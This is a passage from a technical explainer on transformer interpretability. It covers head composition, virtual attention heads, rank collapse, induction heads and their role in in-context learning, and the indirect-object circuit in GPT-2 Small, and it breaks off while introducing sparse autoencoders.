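When a second-layer head computes its queries, keys and values, the residual stream contains both the embeddings and the first layer's outputs. The head can therefore use an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values, and Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition.

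| Type | What happens in "Marie Curie said she came from" | Matrix $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | A first-layer head copies "came" to "from". The query at "from" now matches likely subjects of "came", so the later head attends to "she" | $(W_{QK}^{h_2})^\top$ |
| K-composition | A first-layer head copies "Marie" to "Curie". The key at "Curie" now matches a query for a woman's name, so at "she" the later head attends to "Curie" | $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ |
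| V-composition | A first-layer head copies "Marie" to "Curie". At "she" the later head attends to "Curie" and copies the information about "Marie" | $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ |

Queries and keys can both contain earlier results at once. If $x$ is the embedding and $h(x)$ a first-layer head's output, a second-layer head scores the pair of tokens $i$ and $j$ as

$$\Big(x_i + \sum_{h} h(x)_i\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(x_j + \sum_{h} h(x)_j\Big)$$

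With 12 first-layer heads, this product expands into one term that depends only on the two tokens themselves, 12 terms for Q-composition alone, 12 for K-composition alone, and 144 that combine an earlier head's output in the query with one in the key. A single attention score in the second layer is therefore a sum over 169 paths, while a score in the first layer has only one term.

To measure how strongly two heads compose, Elhage and colleagues use the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They multiply the earlier head's OV circuit by the matrix $M$ through which the later head reads, and divide by the sizes of the two factors:

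$$\frac{\lVert M\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert M \rVert_F \;\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

The head in the previous section's four-dimensional example copied dimensions 1 and 2 into dimensions 3 and 4. A second head with the same OV circuit would read only dimensions 1 and 2, where the first writes nothing, so their V-composition score would be 0. If the second head instead copied dimensions 3 and 4 back into 1 and 2, the product and both factors would each have norm $\sqrt2$, giving a score of $\sqrt2/2$, or about 0.71. The score is below 1, even though the second head uses everything the first wrote, because the formula gives lower scores to heads that work in several directions. Two 64-dimensional heads of equal strength in every direction could score at most $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. Randomly oriented heads in a 768-dimensional stream would score about 0.036 by chance.

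Scores therefore mean little unless compared with chance, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape. In their two-layer model, most pairs of heads scored well below that average. The measure is also easy to miscalculate. Their software reordered the matrices in the product to save computing time, which is valid for eigenvalues but changes the Frobenius norm. After they corrected the error, the model showed more composition than they had first reported.

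Even a correct score measures only the weights. *Talking Heads* (2024) applied the measure to a pretrained model and found signals between heads in subspaces of just one or two dimensions, for query and value composition but not for key composition. A channel that narrow could matter a great deal while hardly raising the score for the whole matrix. A high score can also overstate a connection's importance. As *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) points out, a K-composition term is only one of many in the expansion, so one still has to check that it outweighs the rest.

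### Virtual heads and attention maps

V-composition differs from the other two kinds because its result has the same form as a head. The pair term in $T_2$ has its own attention pattern, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and its own OV circuit, $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. The entry of its pattern for destination $i$ and source $j$ adds up every route through an intermediate token $k$:

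$$\big(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\big)_{ij} = \sum_k A^{h_2}_{ik}\, A^{h_1}_{kj}$$

If a first-layer head attends from "Curie" to "Marie" with weight 0.9, and a second-layer head attends from "she" to "Curie" with weight 0.8, the path through "Curie" contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the virtual head's weight from "she" to "Marie". Each row of the virtual head's attention pattern still sums to one, as in an ordinary head.

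Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a new head in this way. Their effect passes through the later head's softmax, so it depends on the other tokens' scores and can switch attention from one token to another. This lets a head attend by properties that depend on more than one token, such as whether a word follows a woman's first name.

A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 ordinary heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, each of which can form a virtual head. Elhage and colleagues speculate that large models use virtual heads for small jobs that would waste a whole 64-dimensional head, such as carrying the tense of a passage. They often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, perhaps because pairs of previous-token heads already do this. They also suggest that a head that attends to the subject of a sentence could combine with one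 that finds clause boundaries to attend to the subject of the previous clause.

Researchers often display a head's attention pattern as a map of which tokens attend to which. If no other head is in the path, the map correctly shows which tokens the head draws on. When heads compose, the map no longer shows this correctly. With V-composition, the second-layer head's map shows "she" attending to "Curie", although the information the head moves came from "Marie". With K-composition, the same map doesn't reveal that "Marie" caused the attention. The first-layer head's map shows only a token attending to the one before it, which looks unimportant unless one knows that a later head depends on it.

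Attention maps can also overstate how much information a head moves. When nothing matches their query, many heads attend to a default token, often the first in the text, whose value vector tends to be small. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector before drawing a map. This accounts for how much a head moves from each token but not for composition, because the length of the vector at "Curie" doesn't show that some of its content came from "Marie".

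### Pure attention loses the differences between tokens

Path expansion treats the residual stream as a way around each layer. Dong and colleagues studied a network without it, where each attention layer replaces its input rather than adding to it. Every path then has to pass through one head in each layer. They proved that the vectors for all the tokens rapidly become identical. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix with one row per token has rank one when its rows are identical. After a few layers of such a network, "Curie", "she" and "from" would be indistinguishable, and no later layer could recover their syntax or their meaning.

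They measure how far a matrix $X$ is from this state by subtracting the single vector that best fits all its rows. If $\mathrm{res}(X)$ is what remains, then after $L$ layers

$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X^L) \rVert \;\le\; \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \lVert \mathrm{res}(X) \rVert^{3^L}$$

where $\beta$ bounds the size of the weights and $d_{qk}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The norm combines the largest row sum and the largest column sum. If the factor in brackets equals 1 and the tokens start with a residual of 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and below one hundred-millionth after three.

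The exponent is 3 because the residual enters three times. Attention weights differ between tokens only as much as the queries and keys do, which contributes the residual twice. The values that the head averages also differ only by the residual, which contributes it a third time. The more alike the tokens become, the more evenly the heads mix them, and the faster the remaining differences vanish. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) summarises a related finding by Noci and colleagues that the gradient for the query weights also shrinks to zero as the tokens converge, which leaves training almost no signal for adjusting those weights.

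The theorem guarantees collapse only for fairly small weights, but Dong and colleagues observed it more widely. When they removed the skip connections (the additions that carry the stream past each layer) from three encoders, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, all three collapsed on passages from Wikipedia biographies. Keeping the MLP layers did not seem to help, although in theory they slow the collapse. Dong and colleagues warn that this part of the test is unfair because the MLPs received inputs unlike any in their training.

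Skip connections help prevent collapse because they add a path that bypasses every layer and preserves the differences between tokens exactly. The proof of this is rather weak. Dong and colleagues show that infinitely many settings of the weights avoid collapse, but their example sets all value weights to zero, so attention does nothing. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) gives a precise version of the claim for generic weights. It also cites a preprint which finds that skip connections alone can fail and that preventing collapse also requires large weights.

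Layer normalisation can stop the rank from collapsing. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) constructed examples in which attention with layer normalisation and suitable value matrices can settle at any rank from one to full. Dong and colleagues had argued that layer normalisation plays no role because rescaling can't raise a matrix's rank, but this doesn't rule out that it could stop the rank from falling. The 2024 paper also found that the mask used in decoders does not prevent collapse in pure attention, while masks that restrict each token to its neighbours slow it down.

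Dong and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from their theorem, that transformers with skip connections rely almost entirely on short paths. To test it, they trained three six-layer attention networks, one to memorise random labels for sentences, one to sort letters and one to find the outer boundary of a set of points. They made predictions from a random sample of paths of the same length. Paths through one head scored above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks. Long paths did little better than guessing, and the direct path was useless. On this view, a transformer behaves like a collection of shallow networks. Ferrando and colleagues note that Veit and colleagues had already proposed this for residual networks in 2016.

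The model's computation can be deep even when its paths are short, because Q- and K-composition add nothing to the length of a path. A path through a single head in layer 6 counts as short, but the full network computes that head's attention pattern from a residual stream to which five earlier layers have contributed. The experiment is evidence against long chains of V-composition in small networks trained on artificial tasks, and it agrees with the small effect of pair terms in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues. It does not show how much the choice of where to attend depends on depth.

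### What depth requires and what it leaves open

Some computations need more than one layer. The standard example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) points to a proof that a single layer of a standard transformer cannot implement one. Computations with more steps can use more layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) examined a model trained to find paths through trees. In the model's second layer, a head uses K-composition to find the step that leads to the goal, and heads in later layers appear to take the previous layer's result and work one step further back. The evidence for those later layers is weaker because the heads can also communicate through the model's MLPs.

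Other tasks that seem to need several steps can be done in one layer. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on sequences such as "John Mary John", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 Small solves the English version of this task with a chain of heads in several layers. A single layer with one head could do no better than assign each name a probability of about 50%, but a single layer with two heads was always right. One head raises the logits of both names, and the other raises the unrepeated name and lowers the repeated one, so the sum favours the correct answer. A model with two layers of one head each also learned to compose its heads, mainly through queries and keys. The test is very narrow, with six names and only 60 possible sequences, all of which the model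 saw in every training batch. But it does show that two models can solve the same reference problem at different depths.

The architecture therefore constrains order only where one computation uses another's result. If one head identifies "she" as the subject of "came", and another uses this to determine where Curie came from, the first head must be in an earlier layer. This doesn't constrain where the model handles the rest of its syntax. A head in layer 20 could be the first to check whether a verb agrees with its subject, and a head in layer 2 could link "she" to "Marie" by gender, without any parsing. Setting normalisation aside, swapping two neighbouring attention layers wouldn't change any predictions if neither layer reads what the other writes.

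The residual stream makes the order even less strict. The direct path and the other short paths let a late head read a token's embedding, bypassing the layers in between. The model needs no syntactic processing to obtain semantic information already in the embeddings, such as the geographical facts in the embeddings of the transformer that Peters and colleagues tested. A late head can also use a syntactic property that has stayed in the stream since an early layer. The number of the layer where a property first appears is a loose upper limit on how many successive layers the model needed to compute it, since some of those layers may have been doing something else.

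Processing syntax before meaning is thus one of many arrangements that a transformer could learn. Which one it learns depends on training, and the arrangement can change during training. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) followed a two-layer model through training and measured K-composition. For a long time, certain heads in both layers seem to have memorised common token sequences independently, much as they would have in a single wide layer. Later, the first-layer heads began to forget some of these sequences and took on a supporting role, while the second-layer heads began to handle more complex patterns such as nested brackets.

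## Weight analysis of one-layer and two-layer models

Path expansion rewrites a one-layer attention-only model as a sum of terms. In a trained model, each term is a table of numbers that researchers can inspect. Elhage and colleagues trained small decoders without MLP layers and searched these tables for the token combinations that most affect the next prediction. In two-layer models, they found pairs of heads that carry out a simple algorithm, and other researchers have since looked for this algorithm in much larger models.

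### Skip-trigrams in one layer

Each head in a one-layer model has two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The table $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ gives the attention score between any two tokens. The table $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ gives the effect of an attended token on the logit of every possible next token. A prediction through one head therefore involves three tokens: an earlier source token, the current token, and the next token. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram because any number of tokens can lie between the source and the current token. For example, if "Israel" occurs earlier and the current token is "K", one head raises the logit of "nes", as in Knesset, the Israeli parliament.

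Most of the heads use much of their capacity for copying. They attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raise the logits of those tokens. Some handle words that the tokeniser splits when no space precedes them. The name "Ralph", for example, is usually one token after a space, but at the start of a quotation it splits into "R" and "alph". At "R", these heads attend to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". A few other heads depend mainly on position and attend to the current or previous token.

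The tables fully describe the algorithm, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each has some 2.5 billion entries. Searching for the largest entries finds striking examples but doesn't show how typical they are. Single entries can also mislead. A head may have a weight of zero for a skip-trigram because another head already covers it, and attention scores for different current tokens can't be compared directly because the softmax normalizes each row separately.

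The split into two tables also causes errors. A complete list of skip-trigrams would need a separate entry for every triple of source $a$, current token $b$ and next token $c$, but a single head can only multiply two functions of pairs:

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

Suppose a head attends to "keep" with weight 0.5 from both "in" and "at", and full attention to "keep" would raise the logits of "mind" and "bay" by 4 each. After "keep… in", the head adds 2 to both logits, though only "mind" is correct. It cannot support both "keep… in mind" and "keep… at bay" without also supporting "keep… in bay" and "keep… at mind". Elhage and colleagues saw many such cases in the weights but did not measure how much these errors hurt the model's predictions. Other terms may offset them. The direct path could lower "bay" after "in", for instance, but it would do so whether or not "keep" came before.

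### A test for copying

The table $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$ has billions of entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues to find a single number that would identify a copying head. An eigenvector $v$ is a vector that the matrix only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Here $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens, such as plural nouns with positive weights and singular nouns with negative ones. In this example, if $\lambda$ is positive, attending to a plural noun raises the logits of plural nouns and lowers those of singular ones. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, while a copying matrix should have mostly positive ones. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying heads, which agreed with their direct inspection of the tables.

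The test has a mathematical gap, because the eigenvectors of a matrix need not be at right angles to one another. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, with a column for each attended token and a row for each next token:

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Positive eigenvalues therefore indicate copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues also looked at the diagonal of the table, which holds each token's effect on itself, and considered counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. The diagonal was also strongly positive, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the diagonal entries of any matrix have the same sum as its eigenvalues (here $-1+4 = 1+2$).

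It is also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. These heads move grammatical information without repeating any particular word.

### How two layers complete a repeated name

Consider the text "Marie Curie said she came from Poland. Marie", where the next token should be "Curie". A one-layer head can help only if training has taught it that "Curie" is a likely successor to "Marie". It could do nothing with a name that never appeared in the training data. A two-layer model can complete any repeated name with an induction head, which works as follows:

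1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from "Curie" to "Marie" and writes information about "Marie" into the residual stream of "Curie".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a key for "Curie" from the part of the stream where the first head wrote. The key therefore encodes "Marie", the token before.
3. At the second "Marie", the query encodes the current token. It matches the key at "Curie", so the head attends there.
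4. The OV circuit copies the token it finds and raises the logit of "Curie".

The match depends on K-composition. If $i$ is the position of the second "Marie", $j$ that of the first "Curie", and $x$ stands for the token embeddings, the important term in the attention score is

$$x_i^\top\, W_{QK}^{\,\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\,\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$$

This term compares the current token with the token before the source. The source token, "Curie", matters only when the OV circuit copies it. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing. Once the model has produced "Curie", the same heads can match it to the earlier "Curie" and predict "said", and in this way they can repeat a whole passage.

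If this account is right, the heads should work on text with no linguistic structure. Elhage and colleagues drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times, so knowing which words usually follow others was no help. In the repeats, the induction heads attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

The account also predicts that the OV table will have mostly positive eigenvalues, because the head copies, and that the table for the K-composition term will too, because the head matches a token with itself. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this was circular, since they had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition. They replied that strong composition does not determine the sign of the eigenvalues, because a head that avoided matching tokens could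 compose just as strongly.

Elhage and colleagues left virtual heads out of their account, which reduced the loss very little in the test with frozen attention patterns. They also split the remaining terms by layer and concluded that the second-layer heads were most worth studying. The previous-token head may still be indispensable, even if it adds little to the logits directly, because the induction heads depend on it to find the right token.

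In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a stricter test on similar two-layer models. He replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's effect on the loss this preserved, compared with removing the head. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the effect. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, preserved about 65%. Also matching the last two tokens, as when "Marie Curie" helps to find what followed an earlier "Marie Curie", added a further 10%, which left about a quarter of the effect unexplained.

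Elhage and colleagues also had to complicate their own account later. Their original diagram of composition in the two-layer model showed one previous-token head feeding the induction heads and almost nothing else. But because of the software error in their composition scores, the diagram measured how far an induction head's query draws on the same subspace that an earlier head writes to. Matching requires this, so the faulty measure highlighted the induction circuit and filtered out other connections. The corrected diagram keeps the link to the previous-token head, but shows two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens. This extra connection fits Scherlis's finding that induction heads match more than one token. The error affected only this diagram.

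### Why one layer is inefficient

A head in the first layer computes its attention scores from pairs of tokens alone. Its score for "Curie" cannot depend on the "Marie" before it, so no single head can carry out the algorithm above. A large number of heads might still reach the same answer in some other way. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, worked out how large such a model would have to be. In their version of the task, the model must output, for each token, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence. For a sequence of length $n$, they proved that a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision can do this only if

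$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$.

Their proof uses a problem about communication. Alice has $k$ bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If only Alice can send a message, she has to send at least $k$ bits. Now suppose they build a sequence together, in which Bob supplies a marker before each of Alice's bits. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 0, 1 (in bold) and Bob wants the third, the sequence is

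$$0\;\mathbf{1}\;\;0\;\mathbf{0}\;\;?\;\mathbf{0}\;\;0\;\mathbf{1}\;\;?$$

The final "?" has occurred once before, and the bit after that first "?" is the one Bob wants. Any model that solves the induction task therefore outputs that bit.

In a one-layer model, each head's output at the final "?" is a weighted average over the tokens. The weight and value of each of Alice's bits depend on that bit, its position and the final "?", but not on Bob's markers. Alice can therefore send Bob the average over her bits and their total weight, and Bob can add in the markers. This takes roughly $mp$ bits per head, or $hmp$ for the whole layer. The message must contain at least $k$ bits, and $k$ is about half of $n$, so $hmp$ must be at least roughly $n/2$. The proof allows any function to turn the heads' outputs into the answer, so adding an MLP layer on top wouldn't help. A second attention layer would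 help because its keys for Alice's bits could depend on the markers beside them, so Alice could no longer compute her part alone.

The theorem concerns how size must grow and doesn't rule out every one-layer solution. A layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit precision has $hmp \approx 147{,}000$, far more than the roughly 1,000 bits involved in a text of 2,048 tokens, the maximum for the models of Elhage and colleagues. The bound therefore can't explain why their one-layer models failed to learn induction. Training difficulty may be a better explanation. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task, while two-layer ones could learn it.

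Later work has extended the bound to tasks that repeat the lookup. In a two-hop task, the model finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, then does the same lookup for the token it found. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a one-layer attention-only model with $k$ heads cannot solve the task with $k+1$ hops. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), which constructs transformers by hand for particular tasks, cites Sanford and colleagues' bound and uses more than one layer for induction.

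### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using the text it has already read. They measured in-context learning by subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th. The weights of models with MLP layers are too hard to analyse in the same way, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. They took measurements throughout the training of 34 decoders with 1 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters.

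In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (natural-logarithm units). At 0.4 nats, a model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Ordinary one-layer models had no bump and no induction heads, and never learned much from context.

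Two changes made at the same time may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. They mixed each token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. This gives a head directly what it would otherwise need a previous-token head to supply. One-layer models with the change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that matching on the previous token was what the one-layer models lacked.

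Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time, in more than 50,000 ablations. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but they considered the evidence that these heads were its main cause only suggestive. They did not ablate heads in the larger models because of the cost. The ablations removed a head's output but kept its influence on the attention patterns of later heads. A previous-token head acts mostly through that influence, so these ablations would underestimate its importance.

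For large models, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning therefore rested on the heads forming at the same time as in-context learning improved, and on analogy with small models. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that other kinds of composition might form during the same period, particularly in models with many heads. Induction can also work in more than one way, and in GPT-2 they saw signs of a circuit that uses positions. An earlier head attends from the second "Marie" to the first and copies its position, and the induction head shifts this position forward by one and attends to "Curie". This uses Q-composition and requires position signals in the residual stream, which their own models lacked.

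After the abrupt change, the measure of in-context learning stayed near 0.4 nats in every model, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted better, but they gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens. So if larger models are better at learning a new task from a few examples, which is what many people mean by in-context learning, the measure doesn't show it.

### Induction heads and few-shot learning

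Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the two meanings separately in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For few-shot learning, each prompt contained ten solved examples of a task and one more input to answer. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task. Adding that output to a model's activations can make the model perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

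Yin and Steinhardt first found that removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads. Because heads that score high as one type also tend to score fairly high as the other, they removed induction heads again but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still clearly lowered accuracy. On Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew.

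Both groups of researchers can be right about what they measured, but the claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning in larger models now looks wrong. Induction heads may still help models develop this ability during training. In the seven models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads help function-vector heads develop, but they did not test how preventing induction heads from forming would affect function-vector heads.

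*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in three more models: a standard one, one that gained layers during training, and one that reuses its layers. The last two relied more on induction heads than the standard model did, even for few-shot tasks, so the balance depends partly on the architecture.

Adding induction heads does not reliably improve few-shot learning either. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, with or without added short random sequences that were each immediately repeated, using the same amount of computation for all models of the same size. The repetitions increased induction activity but made little difference on standard benchmarks, and on simple tasks such as capitalising a word the best 1-billion-parameter model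 was the one trained on ordinary text alone. Removing the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer still lowered performance more than removing random heads, most of all in the models trained only on ordinary text. Training on the repetitions seems to have spread copying over more heads without making them more useful.

Even for plain copying, the evidence from single heads is mixed. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the top induction head from small open models and measured how well they completed repeated sequences. Removing the head clearly hurt performance in three models but had little or no effect in the GPT-2 family, perhaps because other heads do the same job. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did as much damage or more. A description of attention heads alone is therefore incomplete, though this result doesn't show what the MLP contributes.

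Ordinary transformers readily learn induction heads, but models can also copy without the usual attention pattern. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), resetting the weights of induction heads during training led the model to form more of them than it would have otherwise. When the researchers instead penalised the attention pattern that defines induction heads, some models still learned to repeat random sequences by reading from positions one token away. A test based on the usual pattern would miss these heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) built an explicit copying component into models of 1.7 billion parameters. These models formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied better.

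### Where induction heads sit

In the attention-only models of Olsson and colleagues, induction heads formed in the last layer. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most formed in the lower half. An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, but this requirement rules out only the first layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex but based on the same principle of matching context and retrieving tokens.

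The algorithm can match syntactic or semantic features, depending on what earlier layers have written to the stream. If the vectors for an English word and its French equivalent are similar, a head that matches and copies could translate. Olsson and colleagues found such a head in their 40-layer model. As the model translated a sentence, the head attended to the word in the earlier English, French or German version that corresponded to the next word of the translation. It also passed their test on random tokens. Another head grouped invented phrases by type, matching "January bird" with "April fish" (both a month and an animal) instead of "grey bird". It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right type.

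Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads were slightly deeper than induction heads on average, and tentatively suggested that the deeper heads compute something more abstract. This would fit the usual view that later layers handle meaning. But Olsson and colleagues found a translation head in layer 7 of 40 and a head that copied text literally in layer 21. They chose these heads as illustrations and suspected that later layers had to process the translation head's output further, so the pair can't establish a general order. The translation head does show that a head can match words by meaning in the first fifth of a large model's layers.

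## Circuits found in full language models

Path expansion breaks down once a model has MLP layers, because their nonlinear function mixes the contributions of earlier components. Take a neuron that outputs its input when this is positive and zero otherwise (a function called ReLU), and suppose that two earlier heads add 3 and −2 to its input:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(3-2) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-2) = 3$$

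How much the first head matters depends on the second, so the output does not split into one term per path.

Attention-only analysis leaves out most of the model. In a layer with $d$ residual stream dimensions, the query, key, value and output matrices have $4d^2$ weights in total, while an MLP with the usual $4d$ neurons has $8d^2$, or two thirds of the layer. Elhage and colleagues expected this analysis to explain less than the remaining third, since many heads interact with MLPs. They thought the clearest way forward would require individually interpretable neurons, but they had found few.

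### Superposition

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them take part in several unrelated features, a likely result of the superposition that Olah and colleagues described in an image classifier. When there are more features than neurons, the features' directions must overlap. Three features can share two neurons, for example, if their directions are 120° apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

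A later neuron can read a feature by taking the dot product with its direction and setting negative results to zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are active together, both read as ½, half their true strength. The arrangement therefore works well for features that rarely occur together. But each neuron responds to more than one feature, so someone who studied the two neurons separately would see only mixtures of features.

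### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

Some behaviours of full models depend mainly on attention heads, and researchers can trace these without first analysing the MLPs. In the best-known case, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, a decoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave a higher logit to the correct name than to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model, presumably because it also counts an answer as wrong when the model ranks some third word first.

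Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names and saved each head's output. They then put one head's saved output into the original run, but only along routes that reach the logits without passing through another head. If the logit difference fell by a large amount, they concluded that the head affects the answer directly. They repeated the procedure to find which heads affect the queries of those heads, and so on back through earlier layers. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

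| Class | Heads | Layers (of 12) | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 1, 4 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous-token | 2 | 3, 5 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | 6, 7 | Signal the repetition by a second route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 8, 9 | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and turn later heads away from "John" |
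| Name mover | 3 | 10, 11 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 11, 12 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 10–12 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers, which is a case of Q-composition. They pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the greater effect.

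To test whether the circuit is sufficient, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with random names. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference, their measure of faithfulness. Faithfulness doesn't show that the circuit includes every relevant head, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful. Removing all the name movers from the full model lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took their place. To test completeness, a stricter criterion, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The results agreed for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference.

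The MLP layers are also unexplained. The model still performed well when any single MLP layer other than the first was removed, but failed when all the layers after the first were removed together. The circuit describes how attention heads route the names, but how much the MLPs contribute is unknown.

Early heads in this circuit detect a repeated word, and late heads choose the right person. The heads have to come in this order because each class of heads uses the output of an earlier one, so the circuit gives less support to the usual claim about layers than it first seems to. The circuit also seems to use little information about who gave what to whom. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated "Mary", such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra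 sentence about "John" had no such effect. A model that relied on semantic roles should have handled both changes.

### Sparse autoencoders and subject-verb agreement

Subject-verb agreement is a clearer test of syntax. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next word could be "does" but not "do", because the verb must agree with "athlete", not the nearer noun "managers". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) traced this computation in Pythia-70M, a small six-layer decoder. The units of its circuits are features found by sparse autoencoders instead of heads or neurons.

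A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

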